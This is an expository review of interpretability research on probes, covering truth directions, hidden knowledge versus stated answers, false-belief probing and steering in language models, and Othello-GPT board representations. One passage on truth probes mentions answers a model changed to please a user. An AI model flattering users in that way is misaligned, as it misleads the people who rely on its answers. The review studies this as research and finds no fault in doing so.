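Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By probability of generation, "Volvo" scores above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores above three and ties with "BMW Group" (ties don't count), and "Volvo" scores above two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1, which is perfect knowledge by this definition. But it gives even the right answers less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it scores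 "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group".

The full study covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. They paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model produced at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. A probe trained on all questions, including those the model got wrong, could learn to detect whether the model knows the answer instead of which answer is right.

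The probe gave a higher K than all three external scores for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. The best external score was always P(True), which means the models judged answers better than they produced them, and that part of the gap is visible in their behavior without a probe.

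For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. More surprisingly, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one for some of these questions, which make up 9% of all questions. Under stricter conditions, including a generation probability below 1%, the figure is 7.2%. Luck can explain few of these cases, since the questions about spouses had over 200 candidate answers on average. The probe also can't simply be tracking how likely the model is to give each answer, because these correct answers were among the least likely.

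However, the definition requires the probe to beat every external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. Only the probe was trained on labeled questions. Fine-tuning the model to judge answers to the same 2,000 questions might close much of the gap, as it did for comparisons of numbers. They also did not measure a text-only floor, which would be useful here because all the right answers in the training set matched the wording of a database entry, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. A probe could learn to favor answers that look like database entries. When the model never sampled the correct answer, the researchers added it to the list directly from the database.

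Choosing the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. For Gemma, which had the widest gap in K, accuracy rose by one percentage point. Average accuracy would have been 32% if the samples had always included the correct answer. Most of the knowledge the probe seems to find therefore can't help it pick a better sample, because the model doesn't generate the answer.

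### Asking in a different way

A model that fails to state a fact in reply to one question may state it in reply to another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody outside the companies can probe. Three of its authors had also worked on *Inside-Out*, but the new study uses no probes and defines "encoded" by behavior. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one in which the fact probably appeared in its training data.

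The test set has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Two tasks test whether a model encodes a fact. In one, the model completes the original passage, which breaks off just before the answer. In the other, it answers a question placed at the end of the passage. The model counts as encoding the fact if, on either task, more than half of its gradable responses, out of eight, are correct. To count as knowing the fact, it must pass four separate questions without the passage. Two follow the direction of the original text, and two reverse it, such as "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"

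GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, failures fell to 11 or 12%. In the Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model didn't encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors as size increased. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models already store nearly all these facts and that the remaining difficulty is retrieving them.

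The definitions account for some of this result. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it knows the fact only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model passes each test 90% of the time, independently. It will encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even if it has no special difficulty retrieving them. In practice, a model that fails one question about a fact will probably fail the others too, so the true effect is smaller. The same arithmetic affects the comparison of popular and obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, and it recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of the facts it encoded. If the tests were independent, pass rates of 96% and 89% on each test would give recall rates of 85% and 63%, with encoding near 99% for both groups.

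The results for reversed questions are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the direction of the original text and 74% when it was reversed. With multiple-choice answers, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine. The models could recognize the connection in both directions but produced it more reliably in the direction of the original text.

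When models built for reasoning were allowed to reason, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and at most 20% of those they had not encoded. These questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps the model retrieve what it has stored. Many of the encoded facts were also easier to recover because they needed only a small improvement, such as a correct answer to one more question out of four.

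Calderon and colleagues propose that the right prompt may bring out much of the knowledge that seems available only to a probe. The gap in *Inside-Out* would then depend on how the model was asked. A simple test would be to take the questions where the probe ranked first an answer the model never sampled, and give the model a passage that leads up to each fact. If the model completes a passage correctly, the probe was right about that fact, but prompting can reveal it too.

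### Truth, wording or familiarity?

All of this assumes that a truth probe responds to truth. It could instead respond to the style of a dataset, how plausible a statement sounds, or how often similar statements appeared in the model's training data.

Garg tested whether style alone could separate true statements from false ones by training classifiers on the short sequences of words and letters in each statement, without a language model. The datasets came from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which reported a linear direction for truth. On most of them, the classifiers did about as well as guessing. On statements that place a city in a country, for example, they scored 46%, against 50% for guessing. But they scored 97 to 99% on statements such as "fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", so a probe's high accuracy on those datasets shows almost nothing about the model.

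For a stronger test, Garg trained on one kind of statement and tested on another, because cues in the wording rarely carry over. The table compares text classifiers with the published probes for two sizes of Llama 2. Figures are percentages, and guessing would score 50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Text classifier | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
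| Cities, plain and with "not" | Translations with "not" | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities with "not" | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The first two rows are good evidence against an explanation based on style, because learning only how true number comparisons are worded would not help a probe check Spanish translations. In the last two rows, the probes were trained on only one form of statement, and some misclassified most statements of the other form. The 70B probe trained on plain statements about cities was right about only 37% of the negated ones. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would make this mistake, since "Paris is not in France" still pairs a city with its own country. When the training data includes both forms, that pairing no longer predicts whether a statement is true.

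Model size also matters, since the probe on the 13B model did much better on negated cities than the probe on the 70B model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a weak criterion.

Garg's text classifiers can't rule out that a probe is detecting familiarity, because they have no information about how often Paris and France occur together, while a language model has seen the pair many times. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by using the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. Its multiple-choice questions covered facts in that data and events after the models' release. On rare facts from the training data, a linear probe scored 84% and the models' answers 54%, though the two figures use different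 measures. With no examples in the prompt, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter model scored 80 to 83% on facts in the training data and 61 to 64% on the later events. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter model scored 71 to 78% on the facts and about 51% on the later events, although five examples in the prompt raised its score to 70% on one of the two sets of later events.

The probes worked less well on recent events, although they should have worked almost as well if they detected only plausible wording. Part of this drop came from how Ye and colleagues selected the questions. They had removed every recent question that any of three models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts, which would also remove questions whose true answer sounds plausible.

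The result also fits the familiarity explanation, because facts in the training data are both known and familiar. Separating truth from familiarity requires falsehoods that appear often in the training data. TruthfulQA contains many of these, which makes Li and colleagues' early result more informative than tests on obscure cities. But a probe trained on TruthfulQA answers could learn how true answers are worded in that dataset, so the result isn't conclusive.

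### How far a truth probe carries

If a model has one general representation of truth, a probe trained on trivia should also detect errors in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues tested this on ten datasets. Most probes did better than chance on datasets they weren't trained on, but rarely better than a score based on the model's output probabilities. The probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several separate representations of truth.

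*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing the probes' directions. It describes most pairs as nearly orthogonal, but it uses that term for any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.5. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, which are at right angles.) Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so a value of 0.4 would indicate substantial overlap.

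Cosine similarity can also mislead because it counts directions along which the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight to the directions along which the activations varied more. This weighted similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variance in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

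Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: true by definition, true of the world, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. These probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on answers the model had changed to please a user. A single probe trained on all the data, including those answers, did well on everything.

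They infer from this that general directions for truth exist alongside specific ones, and that training on one kind of data fails to find the general ones. The result doesn't establish this, because a probe could also do well on every kind of truth it had trained on by adding together separate directions that have nothing in common. A better test would leave one kind out of the training data and test the probe on it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions* mentions an earlier study in which probes did better on new tasks after training on more than 40 datasets, which suggests that some of the signal is shared.

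The steering results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* are also evidence against the model using a general truth direction. Steering along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, a probe may read the general direction easily even though the model makes little use of it.

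Difficulty limits how well probes transfer, even within one subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes generalized much less well when checking a statement took a few steps of computation. This makes sense if a probe can only read a judgment the model has already made. A model may have stored that Paris is in France, but it has to work out whether a sum is correct, and it may not do so just from reading the statement.

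### Knowing and saying

A probe for what is true and a probe for what the model will say use different labels, and comparing them can show where an error arises. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, did this for unsolvable mathematical problems, to which models often invent an answer. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing necessary information or adding a contradiction.

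For each of seven models, a knowledge probe was trained to predict whether a problem was actually solvable, and a verbalization probe was trained to predict whether the model's written reasoning treated it as solvable. Both probes read activations from 20 tokens spread across the response. The knowledge probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87, and the verbalization probes had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65.

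Xiros and colleagues interpret these directions as separate representations of knowing and saying. But two probes trained on different labels will usually find different directions, and similarities this high show that the directions overlap substantially. The verbalization probe also has an easy task, because by the middle of a response the model may already have written that information is missing, and the probe can detect this from the text so far.

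The prompts may have inflated the knowledge probe's accuracy too. Xiros and colleagues pooled responses to several prompts, one of which explained why the problem had no solution. They used that prompt only on unsolvable problems. If the pooled data included responses to it, a probe could identify some unsolvable problems just by detecting the prompt.

When given milder hints that a problem might be unsolvable, the models invented fewer answers. Only the verbalization probe's prediction changed in 19 to 55% of cases, depending on the model and the hint, while only the knowledge probe's changed in 7 to 18%. This would happen if the models had already encoded the flaw and the hint made them more likely to mention it. It would also happen if the knowledge probe were detecting some feature of the problem's wording, which the hint leaves unchanged. A text-only baseline, like Garg's for true statements,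 would help distinguish between these explanations.

Xiros and colleagues also report that steering can make the models better at declining unsolvable problems. They cite an earlier experiment by Sanyal and colleagues (2025) in which steering along a direction for solvability did not change the final answers. Steering is good evidence of unused knowledge only if it makes a model decline unsolvable problems more often without also making it decline solvable ones more often, because a general push toward declining would require no knowledge of any particular problem.

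## What a character in a story believes

A person can believe a false statement. Psychologists test whether children understand this with the false-belief task. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is instead of where Sally believes it is.

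In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave language models similar stories. They are a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who studied numbers. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor correctly believes the pitcher contains almond milk if she sees the swap, and wrongly believes it still contains oat milk if she doesn't.

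When Mistral 7B Instruct had to choose between two such answers, it was right in 95% of the true-belief stories but only 33% of the false-belief ones. Guessing would give 50%, so in the false-belief stories the model usually chose what was in the pitcher over what Noor thought was in it. Yet some probes on the same model identified the character's belief fairly well.

### Two labels for each statement

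To train the probes, Zhu and colleagues ended each story with a statement and gave it two labels, one for whether it was true and one for whether the character believed it.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
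| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

The researchers saved the output of every attention head at the last token. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Mistral 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. The researchers trained two linear probes on each head's output, one for each label.

Many attention heads outside the first layers encoded the truth, and the best probes read it with about 98% accuracy. Most probes for the character's belief did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80%. That figure is slightly too high, because picking the best of 1,024 heads on one set of stories favors heads that scored well partly by luck. Over 100 random splits of the data, the ten best heads had average accuracies of 76.5 to 78.3%.

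Something always changes in these stories, so the true statement always describes the new state. That state is usually a bad one, such as a torn net, wilted flowers or crushed tomatoes. A text classifier could therefore predict the truth label well just by learning that statements about damage tend to be true. Zhu and colleagues compared their probes with guessing, not with such a classifier.

No such shortcut works for the character's belief, because the same statement can have either label. The label depends on the combination of what the statement says and whether the character saw the change. A linear rule that weighs these two facts separately can get at most three of the table's four rows right, or 75%, which is close to the best heads' scores. However, such a rule would be perfect on one kind of story and no better than guessing on the other, while the best head scored 81% on true-belief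 stories and 76% on false-belief ones. Some heads therefore seem to combine the two facts. Others may represent both without combining them, in which case a linear probe would fail even though the information is there. Small neural networks, which can combine the facts themselves, were more accurate overall.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran similar probes on a wider range of models in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024). The probes read characters' beliefs more accurately in larger models and in fine-tuned ones. Their accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt, and changes that should have helped could lower it. Because a new prompt can change either the probe's reading or the model's answer, a gap between them under one prompt is not a fixed property of the model.

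### Unused knowledge or a shifted preference?

Zhu and colleagues also steered the models at a few heads (16 in Mistral) whose probes were accurate. They used the belief probe's direction, the reverse of the truth probe's direction, and a joint direction from a probe that sorts statements into the four rows of the table above. The joint direction points toward the last row, which contains false statements that the character believes. The results are percentages of stories, and "both" means that the model was right about both versions of a story.

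| Direction added | Mistral, true belief | Mistral, false belief | Mistral, both | DeepSeek 7B, true belief | DeepSeek 7B, false belief | DeepSeek 7B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Toward "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Joint | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

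The joint direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs but lowered its accuracy on true ones by ten points. The direction for the character's belief did nothing useful by itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal for the truth overpowered it. A simpler possible explanation is that "the character believes it" doesn't favor either milk, because Noor could believe in either. "False, but the character believes it" always describes the old state, so the joint direction may just push the model toward that state in every story.

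The steering vector is the same whether or not Noor sees the swap, so it can't tell the model which version it is reading. A general push toward the old state would raise accuracy on false beliefs and lower it on true ones, as happened here. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to separate what people can tell apart from which answer they prefer, gives a way to measure how much of the effect was a push of this kind. Let H be the share of false-belief stories in which the model names the old state, and F the share of true-belief stories in which it does the same. Its sensitivity is

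d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with z(0.5) = 0. A mere change of preference moves H and F in the same direction and leaves d′ unchanged. If every wrong answer named the other state, Mistral had H = 0.33 and F = 0.05 before steering, so d′ was about 1.2. Afterward H was 0.66 and F was 0.15, so d′ was about 1.4. With 100 stories of each kind, that difference could easily be chance. Most of what steering changed was the model's preference.

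The individual answers support this reading. Steering corrected 33 of Mistral's answers about false beliefs. In 13 of them, the unsteered model had already written the right words after the wrong letter. For example, it picked the option that said Carlos believed a fox had stolen his eggs, then wrote that Carlos believed the nest contained eggs. Steering also spoiled ten answers about true beliefs. In six of these, the steered model attributed the old belief to a character who had seen the change. In another three, including the one about Noor, it gave the right letter, but the scorer didn't recognize the format. Correcting for the mismatched letters and unrecognized formats gives a d′ of about 1.5 before steering and 1.6 after.

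Mistral therefore had hidden knowledge only in a weak sense. Its answers already depended on whether the character saw the change, but a strong bias toward the actual state hid most of the effect. One could check for this without a probe by comparing the probability the model assigns to the old state in the two versions of each story.

There is even less evidence that steering released knowledge in DeepSeek 7B. Steering along the joint direction raised its accuracy on false beliefs by 27 points, but the share of stories in which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. In 23 of the first 24 corrected answers that Zhu and colleagues list, the model had switched from option (b) to option (a), so steering may have changed which letter it preferred. Mistral's corrected answers were split almost evenly between the two letters.

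The joint direction didn't harm Mistral's general abilities. On ToMi, a benchmark with differently written stories, it raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8 to 71.0%, but accuracy on all questions only from 66.0 to 67.9%. We would also expect this if the direction mostly changed a preference.

### How successful models choose between belief and fact

Three later studies examined the internal computations of models that usually answer such questions correctly. They suggest that much of the computation behind the answers happens when the model processes the question and retrieves one of the things mentioned in the story.

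*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), traces this process in Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes her container holds. The model first marks each character, container and drink as first or second. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla, her container and the drink together. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their marks to find the drink's mark ("second"), then uses that mark to find the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these last two steps a lookback.

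The best evidence comes from patching the last token with activations from a story that had the characters in the opposite order and different drinks. If those activations contained the name of a drink, the answer should have changed from "coffee" to the other story's "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it changed to "beer". The copied activations contained a marker for "first", which the model used to look up the first drink in the original story, beer. Patching produced "tea" only after layer 56. A probe for the drink's name at the last token would therefore probably fail in the earlier layers, even though the activations there already mark which drink is the right answer.

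Another lookback handles what characters can see. A sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla creates a mark, which the model looks up from the question between layers 24 and 31. A model that failed at this step could hold all the necessary information at the sentence about Bob and still get his belief wrong, but this is only a guess, because Prakash and colleagues analyzed 80 stories that their models answered correctly. In their main experiments, a character who can't see the other's action doesn't know what happened, and the right answer is "unknown". The model never has to choose between an outdated belief and a fact, the choice Mistral got wrong.

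Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, and had them complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They then swapped activations between prompts to look for a small set of directions that controls the color in the answer. In three models, the directions they found for questions about belief also controlled answers to questions about reality, with 87 to 95% of the strength. Steele and colleagues call these directions a value slot because they hold a color without marking it as believed or real.

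A separate set of directions, called a router, selects whether the model answers with the belief or the fact at the end of the question. In a test of this, a small part of the activations from a prompt about somebody's belief about a different object of a different color was copied into the plain prompt "The cup is". The models usually complete this prompt with the true color. After the copying, they always gave the color Anna believed, not the color from the other prompt. Deleting the belief router from OLMo 2 7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while deleting random directions had almost no effect.

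A linear probe at the color word identified with perfect accuracy whether the color came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But the value slot at that word, which controls the answer, doesn't encode this difference. A text classifier would score just as well as the probe, since "believes" or "In reality" appears a few words earlier. A researcher who saw only the probe's score could easily conclude that the model separates belief from reality at the color word, but the model chooses between them later, at the question.

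This account fits Mistral's errors well. If a model has a weak router for belief and defaults to reality, it will give the actual state whether or not the character knows it. Pushing the model toward the old state would partly compensate. But Steele and colleagues didn't test Zhu's stories, so nobody has shown that a weak router caused those errors.

### Belief, or anything out of date?

A photograph can also be out of date. If a food truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, a photograph taken before the move still shows it on Elm Avenue, but nobody has a false belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares stories about beliefs with stories about photographs and with short Python programs. In Python, `b = a.copy()` preserves the old contents of a list when `a` changes, while `b = a` does not.

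Patching each attention head of Qwen2.5 14B Instruct in turn showed that heads in layers 29 to 35 mostly affected whether the model treated the belief, photograph or copy as out of date, while heads in layers 36 to 46 mostly affected which answer it retrieved. The pattern of effects for out-of-date beliefs correlated at 0.87 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with that for photographs. Steering also transferred between the tasks. A direction computed from photographs shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one computed from beliefs did, and a direction computed from code shifted them about three-quarters as much.

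Sahin and colleagues conclude that the model uses general machinery for detecting that something no longer matches the world. They propose that the resulting signal determines whether a lookback fetches the old value or the current one. Their account and the one by Prakash and colleagues would then describe parts of the same process. They acknowledge that the stories were simple, with only two possible answers, and that the model may also have machinery specific to beliefs.

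If a probe is trained only on stories about people, we can't tell whether it has found a representation of belief or a general signal that something is out of date. Testing the probes of Zhu and colleagues on stories about outdated photographs would help to distinguish the two. The difference matters to anyone using such a probe to monitor what a model represents about other people, because the probe might also respond to an old photograph or a copied list.

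### Stating a belief and acting on it

Steele and colleagues found that language models become able to work out a character's simple belief between 3 and 7 billion parameters. In their test, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Three models with about 3 billion parameters did not reliably say what color Carol thinks the cup is, while three with 7 billion solved the task without worked examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. The smaller models failed partly because of how the researchers asked. One of them, Qwen2.5 3B, was right 87% of the time without examples but tended to answer with the color mentioned last, and four worked examples removed that tendency.

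When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the character saw, Mistral 7B's answer changed accordingly in 99.5% of cases. They used the base model and very short stories, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 33% for Mistral 7B Instruct. But it does show that a model of that size and family can give answers that depend on what a character saw.

Models do worse on longer stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, by Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), tested 41 open models on 192 passages in which one character moves an object while another is present or away. The models had to complete a sentence about where the second character thinks the object is or looks for it. The best model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The best of seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, scored 73.4%. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably changed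 their preference between the object's old and new locations depending on whether the second character had been present. This measure is more informative than accuracy because a constant preference for one location doesn't affect it.

The two studies' results differ partly because Steele and colleagues state outright what a character sees, while the passages used by Trott and colleagues leave the reader to infer it from who is in the room. Phrasing the task as a question raised instruction-tuned models' scores by less than three points on average. Trott and colleagues didn't test closed frontier models, so their results don't show how well the strongest models do.

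A model may also state a belief correctly but fail to act on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of AI agents in a simulated house. Each agent had private information, could enter only certain rooms and could send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent had to work out what its partners didn't know and tell the right one in time. At the end, the researchers also asked each agent what another agent knew. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so that failures wouldn't simply be due to trouble moving around the house.

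On the hard set of tasks, seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed an average of about 5% of tasks and correctly answered 45% of the questions about beliefs on single attempts. The headline result for acting is 0% because it counts only tasks completed in all three attempts. The gap between the single-attempt averages is large, but on the standard set both were about 19%. Juneja and colleagues generated the hard set mostly from examples of tasks that models had failed, which partly explains the low scores for acting. The models also did better on the hard set's questions, which widened the gap and suggests that those questions were easier.

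The failures are better evidence of a problem. Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one case, an agent told its partners which cabinet was right only after they had put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to work in a room the partner could not enter.

It was mostly small, older models that failed to state a character's simple false belief, and lettered answer options made the failure look worse. Even in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the false-belief questions and 81% of the questions about what the character would do next. The larger models tested in 2026 still had difficulty acting on beliefs, but this is a gap between two kinds of behavior, and nobody has yet shown that a probe could close it. Researchers could test this in an open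 model by training a probe for what each partner knows and reading it when the agent sends a useless message. If the probe is right at that moment, the agent had the information and failed to use it.

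## Board positions in Othello and chess models

The rules of a board game determine where every piece is after a sequence of moves and which moves are legal next. Researchers can train a model on lists of moves alone, then use the rules to check whether it plays legal moves and whether a probe can read the board from its activations. Neither check requires human judgment, which is sometimes needed to label a character's beliefs.

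In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on lists of moves from Othello games. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs then flip to that color. A disc can flip many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

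Othello-GPT is a small eight-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four center squares start occupied). Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the board or the rules. In new games, its most likely move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorizing games can't explain this, because another copy trained only on games that avoided one of the four possible opening moves had an illegal move as its most likely one just 0.02% of the time.

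Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. The linear probes labeled at most 80% of squares correctly, and they reached 73% even on an untrained network. Small neural networks used as probes reached 98%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. Othello-GPT therefore looked like a clear case of a model that was competent at a task even though linear probes could not reliably decode the knowledge behind it.

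### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the model and the linear probe but labeled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". The probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

A short game shows how the two sets of labels differ. Suppose White starts with discs on D4 and E5, and Black with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays D3, which traps D4 and flips it to black. White plays C3 and flips D4 back to white. Black plays C4 and flips it to black again. These are the labels for D3 and D4 after each move:

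| Last move | Next to play | Disc on D3 | Disc on D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plays D3 | White | black, "yours" | black, "yours" |
| White plays C3 | Black | black, "mine" | white, "yours" |
| Black plays C4 | White | black, "yours" | black, "yours" |

The disc on D3 stays black, but its relative label changes every turn. The disc on D4 flips twice more after the first move, but its label stays "yours" because the player who just moved has captured it each time.

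To convert one set of labels into the other, let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let t be +1 when Black is to play and −1 when White is, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = m · t.

A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of m and t, but it can't multiply them. If "mine" and "yours" are about equally common on both players' turns, no weighted sum of m and t predicts a disc's color better than guessing. A small neural network can multiply m and t, which explains why the nonlinear probes succeeded on the original labels.

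This also explains why the failed probes scored about 75%. In Garg's sample of positions from random games, 46% of squares were empty. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right on 46 + 54/2 = 73% of squares. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, so it had learned little beyond which squares were occupied.

The relative labels suit the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so a model that represents "mine" and "yours" needs to learn it only once. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend to every second token, and so only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's.

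Linear probes can easily recover the color of each disc. One can read the relative label (whether a disc belongs to the player about to move) with a linear probe and swap the answer on White's turns, or train separate linear probes for Black's and White's turns. The original probe failed because its color label combined whose turn it is with whose disc it is, which the model represents separately. Relabeling won't fix every failed probe, since models encode some properties nonlinearly under any natural choice of labels.

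### What the discs' placement already gives away

An accuracy of 99.6% still needs to be compared with a baseline. Garg built one from simple facts about the list of moves: the move number, whether anyone has played on a square, which player did so and how long ago. Together, these facts describe the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The full list of moves determines the true board exactly, so the maximum score is 1, and the gap between the baseline and 1 is the amount a model can gain by working out the flips.

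The table compares the best probes reported by Nanda and colleagues with Garg's probes, which were trained on less data. The last column shows the share of the possible improvement that Garg's probes achieved.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy, Nanda | Accuracy, Garg | Floor | Room recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% | 74.5% | 80% | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Small neural network | 98.7% | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
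| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white scored below its baseline, so its score gives no evidence that the model tracks flips. The relative probe scored well above its baseline, which means the model has worked out nearly all the flips and a linear probe can read the result. Against a weaker baseline that used only the square and the move number, however, the black and white probe closed 33% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Someone who saw only that comparison could have taken the score as evidence that the model represents part of the board.

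### Changing the board inside the model

Nanda and colleagues next tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board that their probe reads. In each of 1,000 positions, they chose a disc and added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at every layer to make the disc appear flipped. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing.

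Without the edit, the model made an average of 2.72 errors because its predictions still fit the original board. With the edit, it averaged 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which adjusted the activations in several steps using a nonlinear probe, did about as well at flipping discs, with 0.12 errors, and also worked on boards that no legal game could produce.

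These interventions are some of the most convincing in research on probes because the edit had to produce almost exactly the right set of moves for a new position. Random damage, or a general preference like the one in the false-belief experiments, would be very unlikely to do that.

Othello-GPT sometimes has a way to find legal moves that doesn't depend on its representation of the full board. From about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the probe had all 64 squares right. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the model's representation of the board in late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use the board even when it has a shortcut.

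In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that the board can be decoded in some places where editing it has no effect. They trained Othello models with one to eight layers. Even a model with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves 95% of the time. Linear probes read the relative board from one-layer models about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer model, where they were right on 91% of squares, about ten points above Garg's floor.

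To test whether a model uses the board that the probe reads, researchers took a position with two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the model on the game with B, then changed the activations at one layer so that the probe would read the board that A produces. If the model uses the board at that layer, its predictions should shift toward those it makes after A. Editing the middle layers of the eight-layer model produced this shift, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the probes there were right on 99.5% of squares. Edits to the one-layer model also had no effect, while a model with four layers and one attention head behaved much like the eight-layer one.

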